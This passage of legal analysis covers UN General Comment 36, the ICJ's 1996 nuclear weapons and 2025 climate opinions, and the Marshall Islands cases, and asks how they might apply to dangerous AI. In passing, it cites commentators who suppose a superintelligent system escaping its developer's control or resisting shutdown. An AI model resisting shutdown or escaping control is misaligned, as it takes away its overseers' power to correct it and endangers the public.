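The opening words, "threat or use", cover all weapons of mass destruction, "in particular nuclear weapons". A threat may kill nobody, but under paragraph 7 a state can violate Article 6 just by creating a life-threatening situation. The Committee cites its decision in *Chongwe v. Zambia*, which concerned an opposition politician whom police had shot and wounded. A policy of deterrence is quite different from that case because it may never hurt anyone.

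The Committee did not define weapons of mass destruction. In 1948 a UN commission had defined them as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. If the Committee meant the same thing, the term might cover an AI system built to kill on that scale. A general-purpose system that escaped its developer's control would be harder to include because nobody had made it or used it as a weapon.

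The Committee describes weapons of mass destruction as "indiscriminate in effect" and of a nature to destroy life "on a catastrophic scale". Here it departs furthest from the Court, which was not certain that every use of nuclear weapons would break humanitarian law. The Committee treats the whole class as indiscriminate, but in this paragraph it gives no evidence for that and does not discuss smaller weapons.

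The phrase "may amount to a crime" leaves other bodies to decide which uses are criminal and which crimes they involve. During the drafting, Shany mentioned war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide as possibilities.

**Proliferation, weapons programmes and stockpiles.** States must take "all necessary measures" to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to non-state actors such as terrorist groups. They must not develop, produce, test, acquire, stockpile, sell, transfer or use them, and must destroy existing stockpiles. The list does not mention possession, although a state could hardly meet these obligations and keep its weapons.

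Under General Comment 36, states must also take adequate measures to protect against the accidental use of weapons of mass destruction. This clause comes closest to the fear of losing control of an AI system, because a state can breach it without intending to hurt anyone.

The Committee's whole list of duties is followed by the words "all in accordance with their international obligations". A non-nuclear state can read them as a reminder that treaties already require what the Committee demands, while a nuclear power can read them as a limit, so that it must destroy its stockpile only as far as some other rule requires. Salvioli's point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the nuclear powers' reading, since the Committee knew that the treaty tolerates five arsenals for the time being and still chose to refer to existing obligations. Alyn Ware, a disarmament campaigner, reports in InDepthNews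 that the accompanying note cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the nuclear test ban treaty and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The 2017 treaty would settle the question for states that have joined it, but no nuclear-armed state has.

Under General Comment 36, states must respect their obligations to "pursue in good faith negotiations" for nuclear disarmament. The Court had said that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. De Frouville had asked the Committee to reflect the Court's wording, but the final text mentions only pursuing negotiations.

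States must give adequate reparation, under the ordinary principles of state responsibility, to victims whose right to life has been or is still being harmed by the testing or use of weapons of mass destruction. This may be the most immediately useful clause, because many people who lived near the test sites are still alive. The drafters planned to cite the Committee's earlier recommendation that France compensate victims of its nuclear tests.

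### Does "incompatible" close the survival exception?

The Court had found the use of nuclear weapons "generally" contrary to humanitarian law but had left open whether it could be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The Committee wrote "incompatible" without "generally" and mentioned no exception. It had just deleted "prima facie" because the phrase might allow an exception, and it states in paragraph 2 that no emergency, even one that threatens "the life of the nation", justifies suspending the right to life. Its members very probably meant the rule to apply even to a state about to be destroyed.

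A government that wanted to keep the exception could find some support in General Comment 36. The Committee wrote in paragraph 70 that aggression violates Article 6 "ipso facto", but in paragraph 66 it used the looser phrase "incompatible with respect for the right to life". It also accepted in paragraph 67 that an emergency threatening the nation's life may be relevant to whether a particular killing is arbitrary. Under paragraph 64, killing that complies with humanitarian law and the rest of international law is generally not arbitrary. If a court decided that a last-resort nuclear strike could comply with humanitarian law, paragraphs 64 and 66 would lead to different conclusions about it.

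The Committee seems to reason that weapons of mass destruction are indiscriminate, that indiscriminate attacks break humanitarian law, and that such attacks therefore violate Article 6. Each step after the first follows from paragraph 64. The argument depends on whether every use of these weapons is indiscriminate, a question the Court could not answer. The Committee had no new evidence about small nuclear weapons, and its expertise is in human rights rather than weapons.

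The word "incompatible" mainly adds a clear position from a respected body where the Court had given none. A lawyer can now cite an official interpretation of a widely ratified treaty against the survival exception, but a judge who thought the 1996 opinion was right about the facts would not have to accept that interpretation.

### Autonomous weapons and the burden of proof

In paragraph 65 the Committee said that states engaged in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of weapons must always consider their impact on the right to life. Its example is autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which raise difficult questions, including who is legally responsible for what they do. It concluded that such systems should not be "developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, unless their use is shown to comply with Article 6 and other applicable rules.

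In July 2016 the members of the UN Human Rights Committee failed to agree on the main sentence and left it in brackets. They added a reference to peacetime partly because, the week before, police in Dallas had used a robot to deliver the bomb that killed a man who had murdered five officers. By the time they returned to the paragraph on 3 April 2018, some states had argued that new weapons were a matter for humanitarian law and not for the Committee, and several had asked it to remove the sentence. The Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) covers the debate in detail.

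Christof Heyns of South Africa wanted to keep the sentence because the comment had to remain relevant for ten or twenty years. De Frouville wanted to cut it because the Committee had no experience of the subject, though he thought that a weapon that operated without significant human intervention and had incalculable consequences would be incompatible with Article 6 anyway. Iwasawa was also reluctant to keep it. Shany opposed a complete ban. He said that machines lack compassion but also lack the fear and hatred that lead soldiers to commit war crimes, and that they can sometimes be more precise than older weapons.

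Shany had first suggested leaving out development, so that the Committee would address only the use of these weapons. Ahmed Fathalla of Egypt objected. At the end of the meeting, Shany read out the wording "developed or put into operation", which would have covered development even without deployment. The final text is "developed and put into operation". On a strict reading, the warning does not apply to a state that develops such a weapon without deploying it, although that state must still consider the weapon's impact on the right to life.

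The sentence is useful to people worried about AI mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. In 1996 the Court looked for a rule prohibiting nuclear weapons rather than one permitting them, whereas under paragraph 65 a state should establish that using an autonomous weapon is lawful before it does so. Cleveland had argued for "must" instead of "should" because it was stronger, but Shany thought that "must" would require dropping the reference to development. The sentence covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a company that builds a powerful AI model for civilian customers.

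### Foreseeable threats and private companies

A dangerous civilian system would instead come under the Committee's general account of the duty to protect life. Under paragraph 6, deprivation of life includes "foreseeable and preventable" harm caused by an act or an omission, so a state can violate Article 6 by failing to act. Paragraph 18 requires states to adopt appropriate laws or other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and companies.

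The standard is due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable steps against harm but not to guarantee that none occurs. Paragraph 21 limits this duty to positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on the state. Its examples are mostly familiar, such as protecting people from criminals and armed groups, keeping lethal weapons from unauthorised people, and supervising private hospitals, transport companies and security firms.

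The members chose the word "foreseeable" deliberately. The 2016 draft had referred to "all possible threats", and Rodríguez Rescia asked whether that would oblige states to prevent childhood diseases. At the same meeting, Iwasawa proposed deleting the reference to private persons and entities, but Shany kept it because the sentence would otherwise have been too abstract.

Paragraph 22 extends the duty to people abroad. States must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, are consistent with Article 6 if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people in other countries. A government that hosts a leading AI developer therefore has duties toward people abroad whom the developer's system might kill. Advocates of AI regulation now rely on these duties.

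The obvious difficulty is foreseeability. For the duty to protect people from private actors, the Committee cites the European Court of Human Rights' 1998 judgment in *Osman v. United Kingdom*, about a family whom the police had failed to protect from an obsessed teacher. That court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to particular people. Extending this test to a danger that might affect everyone at an unknown date goes further than the Committee's examples, and a government could say that experts disagree about whether the danger exists. One could reply that the Committee calls climate change one of the most serious threats to future generations' ability to enjoy the right to life, so a threat need not be immediate or aimed at a known person.

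Under the precautionary principle in environmental law, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. The Committee tells states to "pay due regard" to the principle, but only in paragraph 62, on the environment. Shany called it a controversial concept to which a number of states had objected, and resisted de Frouville's proposal that states should "implement" it. Paragraphs 18 and 21 do not mention precaution, so a lawyer applying the principle to AI would have to argue by analogy from the environment.

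States must take "all necessary measures" on weapons of mass destruction, but only reasonable measures against threats from private actors in general. Whether a particular AI system counts as a weapon of mass destruction would therefore affect how much a government has to do about it.

### Which nuclear powers it reaches

In 2018 the Covenant had 172 parties, including every nuclear-armed state except China, according to the Arms Control Association. The eight nuclear-armed parties are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but need not carry out its terms. The comment's main advantage over the 2017 ban treaty is that the other eight have already accepted the article the Committee was interpreting.

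They have not accepted the interpretation. IALANA (2019), a lawyers' association that campaigns against nuclear arms, stresses that UN human rights bodies' comments are generally considered "authentic" interpretations. In treaty law that term usually means an interpretation agreed by the parties, and several parties told the Committee that it was wrong. "Authoritative" would be a fairer word, and it fits the great weight the Court gives the Committee's readings.

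Clark (2021), in *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons*, describes the law on these weapons as growing gradually, with each body building on what others have written, and he notes that the Committee adopted the comment by consensus. Its eighteen experts, from different legal traditions, agreed where fourteen judges had divided evenly, partly by choosing words that people who disagree can all accept, such as "may amount to a crime" and "in accordance with their international obligations". Two participants, Iwasawa and Cleveland, later became judges of the International Court of Justice, and their remarks on the drafts suggest that they would not always read the comment the same way.

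The most damaging objection to applying Article 6 to nuclear weapons may be territorial. A state that uses a nuclear weapon would normally kill people in another country. The United States holds that the Covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and under its jurisdiction, which would put almost any nuclear strike outside Article 6. The Committee disagrees, and paragraph 63 covers people abroad whose right to life a state's "military or other activities" affect directly and foreseeably. France and Norway thought this went beyond the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The same disagreement would arise if a company's AI system killed people outside the company's home country.

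No court appears to have based a decision on paragraph 66. Peter Weiss, a veteran disarmament lawyer, welcomed it in a talk published by LCNP but called it "somewhat mysterious", because so little had changed in practice since the Committee's comment of 1984. Few cases could raise the question because individuals can complain to the Committee only about states that have joined a separate protocol, and among the nuclear powers only France and Russia have. In 1995 two residents of Tahiti, Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, complained about France's nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Committee found their complaint inadmissible the following year because they had not shown that the tests threatened their lives closely enough to make them victims. A complainant could now cite paragraph 7 of the 2018 comment, under which a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies, but would still have to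 show that the danger affected them personally.

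## The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and its proposed AI counterpart

The disarmament clause in General Comment 36 goes back to part 2F of the formal answer in the Court's 1996 opinion, where all fourteen judges agreed that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament. Campaigners now want a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every domain. A similar duty to negotiate would help them, because a government bound by it could not lawfully refuse to discuss a ban.

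### How the Court derived the duty

In paragraph 98 the International Court of Justice explained why it was raising disarmament. It had been unable to decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and it thought international law would suffer for as long as states disagreed about the legality of such deadly weapons. Complete nuclear disarmament seemed to the court the best way to end the disagreement.

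That is a reason to want disarmament, but it does not oblige anyone to negotiate. The judges relied on Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty for that obligation. Under it, each party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article was part of a bargain in which five states kept their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the others promised not to acquire any and received the Article VI commitment in return.

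In paragraph 99 the Court held that states must achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith, although Article VI does not mention reaching an agreement. Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, which require an effort, from obligations of result, which require success. If two nuclear powers negotiate seriously for ten years and then fail to agree on inspections, neither has broken an obligation of conduct. On the Court's reading they must still reach a disarmament agreement, but the Court did not explain when their failure would become a breach, or which of them would be responsible.

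The judges gave little argument for this step. They also applied the phrase "strict and effective international control" to nuclear disarmament in part 2F, whereas in Article VI it describes the treaty on general disarmament. The best support for their reading is the principle of good faith, which they discussed in paragraph 102. A government that attends talks for decades while making sure they fail is not negotiating in good faith, so a duty to negotiate includes a duty to try to agree. It is less clear that a government has broken the treaty if it honestly tried and failed.

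Most states have accepted the Court's wording. In December 1996 the General Assembly called on all states to begin negotiations in 1997 on a convention banning nuclear weapons, and it has passed a similar resolution every year since. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a campaign fact sheet, reports that in 2002, 161 states voted for the paragraph containing the Court's conclusion, with four against and one abstention. It also links the conclusion to the nuclear powers' "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which they gave in 2000 at a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties.

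### Whether it binds states outside the treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Whether they must negotiate disarmament depends on whether the duty also exists in customary law.

The opinion can be read as saying that the duty binds all states or only the treaty's parties. Part 2F begins "There exists an obligation" and does not identify who has it. In paragraph 100 the Court said that the duty "formally concerns" the treaty's parties, who then numbered 182. It also said that nearly all states had taken part in unanimous General Assembly resolutions on nuclear disarmament, starting with the Assembly's first resolution in 1946, and that realistic disarmament needs every state's cooperation. But needing every state's cooperation does not mean that every state is legally bound to cooperate, and the Court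 did not use the word "customary" in this passage.

Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade of Brazil made the fullest case for a customary duty in a 2016 dissent, which the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) sets out. He pointed out that the yearly follow-up resolutions address all states and refer to the duty without mentioning the treaty. In resolutions of 1995 and 2009, the Security Council had also called on all UN members to pursue negotiations in good faith. He also argued that General Assembly resolutions are valid for every member, including those that voted against them.

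His last argument would give the Assembly the power to legislate, which few governments would accept. The Security Council evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 1995 resolution urged states to negotiate "as provided for in Article VI", which refers to the treaty. Above all, the 1996 Court had refused to infer a customary ban on nuclear weapons from resolutions that many states opposed. By the same standard, a customary duty to disarm is hard to establish against the few nuclear-armed states that stayed outside the treaty.

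### The Marshall Islands go to court

The Marshall Islands tried to enforce the duty in court. The United States had tested nuclear weapons there from 1946 to 1958 while administering the islands for the United Nations. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications against all nine states that it said possessed nuclear weapons. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had standing declarations that accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept it for these cases, and none did.

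In the International Court of Justice case *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Marshall Islands alleged that Britain had breached Article VI and customary law because it had not pursued and concluded disarmament negotiations, was improving its nuclear weapons and planned to keep them indefinitely. It also accused Britain of preventing most non-nuclear states from carrying out their share of the duty. It asked the Court to order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations.

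Britain raised five objections. It argued that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its case, that exclusions in the two states' declarations barred the case on two grounds, that the Court could not decide the case without the other nuclear powers taking part, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. On 5 October 2016 the Court upheld the first objection and did not decide the rest.

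The Court can only decide disputes, so the Marshall Islands had to show that the two governments held clearly opposite views about whether Britain was meeting its obligations, and that Britain knew this, or could not have been unaware of it, when the case began. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged the nuclear powers to intensify their efforts, which the Court considered an appeal rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, it had said that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". The Court found this too general because it did not specify what Britain had done wrong, and noted that Britain had not attended. The judges also refused to count the lawsuit as evidence of a dispute, since a state could then create one simply by suing.

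The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham of France decided it with his casting vote. India had attended the Nayarit conference, according to vLex's law report *Marshall Islands v India*, but the Court dismissed that case too, by nine votes to seven. The vote in the Pakistan case was also nine to seven, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, which covers all three judgments. Abraham wrote that he had once had reservations about the strict approach to disputes but felt bound by the Court's recent decisions, although the Court has no formal system of precedent.

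Several dissenters thought the majority had invented the awareness requirement. James Crawford of Australia argued that a dispute can arise between groups of states at international meetings, and that the Marshall Islands had joined one side of a long disagreement with the nuclear powers. Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf sided with the Marshall Islands only in its case against Britain. Both countries belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and British ministers had publicly defended a step-by-step approach over immediate talks on complete disarmament. Mohammed Bedjaoui, who had presided over the Court in 1996 and was the judge chosen by the Marshall Islands, complained that the country could bring the same case again after sending Britain a short diplomatic note.

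Bedjaoui's complaint is persuasive, since even Hisashi Owada of Japan, who voted with the majority, accepted that a new application might avoid the objection. Hanqin Xue of China replied for the majority that states would lose confidence in the Court's jurisdiction if others could sue them without warning. Bedjaoui also warned that Britain might react by withdrawing its consent. Britain amended its declaration in 2017 to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the treaty's four other recognised nuclear powers also take part, which makes a second attempt almost impossible.

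Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia agreed that a dispute existed, but voted against hearing the case because he thought the Court could not fairly judge Britain's conduct without hearing the states it would have had to negotiate with. A diplomatic note could not have solved this problem. Xue similarly doubted whether a collective failure could be treated as a series of lawsuits between pairs of states. Their objection follows from the Court's 1996 reading, because if the duty is to reach a result that needs everyone's agreement, no state can fulfil it alone. The objection is weaker against the claim that Britain had opposed starting talks, since a government can vote for negotiations, or attend them, whatever its rivals do.

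A duty to negotiate about AI would face the same two obstacles. The states with leading developers would have to consent to a lawsuit, and each could blame the others for the lack of a treaty. The 2016 judgments also left the duty largely untested, because the Court never decided whether Britain had breached Article VI or whether India and Pakistan had any duty to negotiate.

### The treaty that non-nuclear states made without the others

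Non-nuclear states had meanwhile begun to look for a way to proceed without the nuclear powers. At the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers rejected calls to negotiate a comprehensive convention. Disarmament advocates turned to a simpler treaty that would ban the weapons first and leave most of the technical work of eliminating them for later. Three intergovernmental conferences in 2013 and 2014, including the one in Nayarit, built support by focusing on what nuclear weapons do to people.

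Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a retrospective from the physicians' campaign that helped bring about the 1996 opinion, gives the Court much of the credit for the General Assembly's decision to open negotiations on a ban. It attributes the decision to the Court's finding that no comprehensive ban existed, together with the duty to negotiate. The link is plausible, since in 2014 a group of non-nuclear states presented a ban as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI requires. But the Assembly's decision came twenty years after the opinion, and the humanitarian conferences probably contributed more to it.

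On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the talks, voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, stockpile, transfer or use nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, let another state station them on their territory, or help anyone else do these things. A nuclear-armed state may join if it accepts a plan to destroy its weapons irreversibly, by set deadlines and under verification.

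Parties to the treaty may not make reservations. They may withdraw if extraordinary events endanger their supreme interests, but withdrawal takes effect only after twelve months, and not while they are in an armed conflict. A party under invasion therefore cannot leave in order to use a nuclear weapon, so for its members the treaty settles the question the Court left open about extreme self-defence.

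By September 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has any NATO member, or Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. North Korea voted to open the negotiations but did not attend them. The treaty shows that most of the world can conclude a ban even when the owners of a technology refuse to take part. Its members can claim to have done their part under Article VI, but they had no warheads to give up, and the treaty does not bind the states that do have them.

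### What the AI proposals take from the nuclear record

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne calls on Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it worldwide. In 2025 he joined the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures in calling for a prohibition until there is broad public consent and scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely. That prohibition could be lifted once those conditions were met, whereas the 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons permanently.

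Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He argues that nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence and that leading scientists are warning of the opposite result. The story supports putting the burden of proof on developers, which the Court declined to do for nuclear weapons when it said they need no prior authorisation. Browne writes that even with the weapons under human command, the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck, and he expects less luck with a system that could resist being shut down.

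His plan, like the route to the 2017 treaty, has willing states act first, and it has the same weakness. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A British ban could restrict companies working in Britain, but a coalition without the United States and China might cover few of the systems it was meant to stop, even if many other states joined.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, propose a stricter treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online material, they call for an international ban on frontier AI (the most advanced systems), with monitoring and strict enforcement. They say the treaty's members might have to use military force against a country that pressed on despite international pressure. They take the idea of verification from the treaties on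 nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement.

These precedents vary in quality. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on international inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of verification. The strike on Iran shows that a government was willing to use force against a nuclear programme, but that does not make the force lawful. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. A group of states cannot add another exception by signing a treaty among themselves, least of all against a country that has not joined. Lawful enforcement would therefore probably have to go through the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

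Yudkowsky and Soares expect most governments to comply willingly once they understand that building superintelligence is suicide. Governments that agree nobody can win a nuclear war have kept their weapons anyway, which seems to count against this. But a state can benefit from a nuclear weapon for decades without firing it, because the weapon deters its enemies, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would kill its owners soon after they built it. Their argument holds only if governments share that view. They concede that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power, and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, might be reckless enough to build it.

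The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed to much less. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. As announced, the dialogue commits the two governments to talk, but not to pursue a ban or conclude a treaty.

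### What could replace Article VI

None of these proposals includes a claim that governments are already legally obliged to negotiate about AI. The 1996 duty cannot simply be transferred to AI, because the Court found it in the text of a treaty and no equivalent treaty covers AI. Article VI was also part of a bargain in which most states renounced nuclear weapons, and no state has yet renounced advanced AI in exchange for a promise from the countries leading its development. If a future treaty let a few countries keep their most powerful systems, the others would have good reason to demand a clause like Article VI. The nuclear experience suggests that they should also ask for a deadline and a court with jurisdiction, which Article VI lacks.

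Without a treaty, the principle of good faith does little to establish a duty to negotiate on AI. The Court used it to explain how states must perform Article VI, but said in a 1988 judgment between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith is not itself a source of obligations. UN resolutions are not yet a substitute for a treaty either. Cançado Trindade could cite decades of resolutions calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons, while the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in 2024, encouraged safe and trustworthy systems for civilian purposes and did not call for a ban on any AI system.

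Article VI also covers "a treaty on general and complete disarmament", which is not limited to nuclear arms. The 1946 resolution that the Court cited also aimed to eliminate all major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". A lawyer could therefore argue that the treaty's parties must already negotiate about any AI system built as such a weapon. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but the Court's unanimous conclusion concerned only nuclear disarmament, and no government appears to read Article VI this way. The argument would also not cover a civilian system that escaped its developer's control, which is the danger Browne, Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

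The general duty of states to cooperate more plausibly covers such a system, because it does not depend on anyone using a weapon. Cooperation in solving international problems is among the purposes in the UN Charter, and the General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations describes it as a duty. The Court's 2025 climate opinion treats cooperation to protect the climate as an obligation under customary law. But a general duty to cooperate may not require states to negotiate a particular treaty. In 2018 the Court held that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate with Bolivia over access to the sea, despite decades of talks, the Charter's rules on settling disputes peacefully, and resolutions of the Organization of American States that encouraged negotiations. A court might therefore accept that governments must share information about a grave AI danger and consult the states it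 threatens, without requiring them to negotiate a treaty. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing could do much to meet that duty even if it never produced a ban.

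## The 2025 climate opinion and the duty to prevent global harm

A government could consult its rivals about dangerous AI and still do nothing about the companies on its own territory. Whether international law allows that depends on a different customary duty, to prevent serious harm to others. The Court gave its fullest account of that duty in its climate change advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, which addressed what governments owe one another when ordinary, lawful activities threaten everyone.

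The General Assembly had requested the opinion in resolution 77/276 of 29 March 2023, after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. It asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, both for other states and for present and future generations. It also asked what legal consequences states face when their acts or omissions have caused significant harm.

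Fourteen judges took part, as in 1996, but they were unanimous on every part of the answer, which the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) sets out in full. They found that the climate treaties contain binding obligations, and that customary law separately requires all states to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate in doing so. Human rights law also requires states to take the measures needed to protect the climate. A state that breaches any of these obligations must stop, may have to give assurances that it will not repeat the breach, and owes reparation to injured states that can prove a sufficiently direct causal link. Eleven of the judges added opinions or declarations of their own, alone or jointly, so they probably did not agree on all the reasoning.

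The Court called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life" (paragraph 456), but it did not derive a special rule for existential dangers from this. It limited its answer to existing obligations because a court cannot anticipate what lawmakers may do (paragraph 100). The scale of the danger affected how strictly the judges applied the existing rules, as the destructive power of nuclear weapons had in 1996.

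### From smelter fumes to the climate

The Court traced the duty to prevent harm back to an arbitration between the United States and Canada over fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, the Court said more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It later applied the duty to environmental damage between neighbours, as in a 2010 judgment on a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed on a river it shares with Argentina.

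Most governments in the climate proceedings accepted that this duty exists, but some denied that it covers the climate. They argued that it concerns harm that passes directly from one state to another, whereas climate change builds up from emissions everywhere. The Court answered them in paragraph 134 by quoting paragraph 29 of the nuclear weapons opinion, under which states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and "of areas beyond national control". It concluded that the duty "is not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm" and applies to global environmental concerns.

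The quoted sentence extends the duty to places such as the high seas. It does not mention harm that accumulates from many sources. The Court gave its reasons on that point in paragraphs 276 to 279, where it held that a state must consider the combined effect of activities under its control and those of others, even if each would be insignificant alone.

The sentence made little difference in 1996, but in 2025 it became one of the main supports for a duty on every state. The Court also cited its 1996 reference to "generations unborn" to explain why states must take future generations into account. This did not give future generations a separate right. Fairness between generations guides how other rules are interpreted but cannot override them (paragraph 157).

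### What due diligence requires

The duty to prevent harm is an obligation of conduct. The Court took the standard from its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, which said that a state must use all means reasonably available to it but need not succeed. A government that regulated a dangerous industry competently would not have broken the rule if an accident happened anyway, while one that never examined the industry could break it even if nothing went wrong.

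The duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has happened yet. Courts must consider probability and severity together, and the greater they are, the more a state has to do (paragraph 275). Suppose a factory has an even chance of polluting a shared river, while a laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a disease that kills everyone on both banks. The laboratory's government may well owe more care, because its accident is less likely but much worse. The Court gave no formula for combining probability and severity, and did not say how improbable a catastrophe must be before a government may ignore it.

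Paragraphs 281 to 299 describe the factors that determine what a state must do.

| Factor | What the Court expects of a state |
|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | Laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover public and private operators, with enough vigilance to make them work |
| Science and technology | Actively seeking the information needed to judge the risk, and using readily available technology to reduce it |
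| International standards | Taking account of current norms, including non-binding ones |
| Capabilities | Doing more if it has more money, expertise and administrative capacity |
| Precaution | Not delaying prevention because the science is uncertain |
| Risk assessment | Assessing the possible effects of particularly significant projects in advance |
| Notification and consultation | Informing and consulting other states when this is necessary to work out how to prevent harm |

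The Court called the standard of diligence for climate change "stringent", partly because the risk is "indisputably established" (paragraphs 137 and 138). It added in paragraph 300 that whether a risk exists, and what diligence it requires, should be determined objectively. A government therefore cannot meet the duty just by sincerely believing that the danger is small. In 1996 the Court had left states to judge the risk of nuclear escalation for themselves.

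The duty to cooperate is also weaker in one respect than the 1996 duty on disarmament, because it does not require states to conclude climate treaties. They must still make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action (paragraph 304). They may not present these efforts as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny, and the customary duties provide a standard for judging whether existing treaties are still adequate or new ones are needed (paragraphs 306 and 307).

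### Why the treaties did not displace general law

Some high-emitting countries argued that the climate treaties were *lex specialis* and left no room for other rules. They said the treaties were a carefully negotiated compromise that judges should not upset by adding obligations from customary law. The Court rejected this argument, a step that IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) calls crucial.

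The Court applied the International Law Commission's test, under which a special rule displaces a general one only if the two actually conflict or if states evidently intended the special rule to exclude the other. It found no conflict and no such intention, since the treaties' preambles refer to other rules and the parties could have excluded those rules had they wished. By the same reasoning, it rejected the claim that the Paris Agreement had replaced the ordinary law on compensation. Its article on loss and damage is about cooperation, not liability, and its compliance committee cannot settle disputes.

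The special law mattered more in 1996, when it left the right to life almost no role of its own. Under the 2025 opinion, the climate treaties and customary law inform each other but remain separate. A state that fully complies with the treaties has probably done most of what customary law requires. A state that is not a party to them and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply with customary law (paragraph 315).

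This part of the opinion could matter if governments reach a modest AI agreement. If customary law already required them to prevent harm from AI, a promise to share information would not be their whole duty unless the agreement showed that they intended this. A state that refused to join might then have to justify its own policies.

### Companies, many polluters and uncertain causes

Governments produce only part of the world's emissions, and some argued that they were not responsible for what private companies emit. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies with due diligence, so the companies' conduct need not be attributed to it (paragraph 428). Among other cases, the Court cited its 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, which held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy from the militants who seized it. Granting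 exploration licences or subsidies for fossil fuels can also be part of a state's wrongful conduct (paragraph 427).

Governments had also argued that no single state could be responsible for a problem they all caused. The Court pointed out that scientists can estimate each state's share of emissions. According to figures it quoted, developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4 per cent. An injured state may bring a claim against one responsible state without suing the rest (paragraphs 430 and 431).

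In the Marshall Islands' 2016 case against Britain, by contrast, Judges Tomka and Xue doubted that the Court could judge one state's part in a collective failure to negotiate. Both voted for the Court's answer in the 2025 climate opinion. Their two positions are compatible because a state can limit its own companies' emissions without anyone else's agreement, but it cannot negotiate alone.

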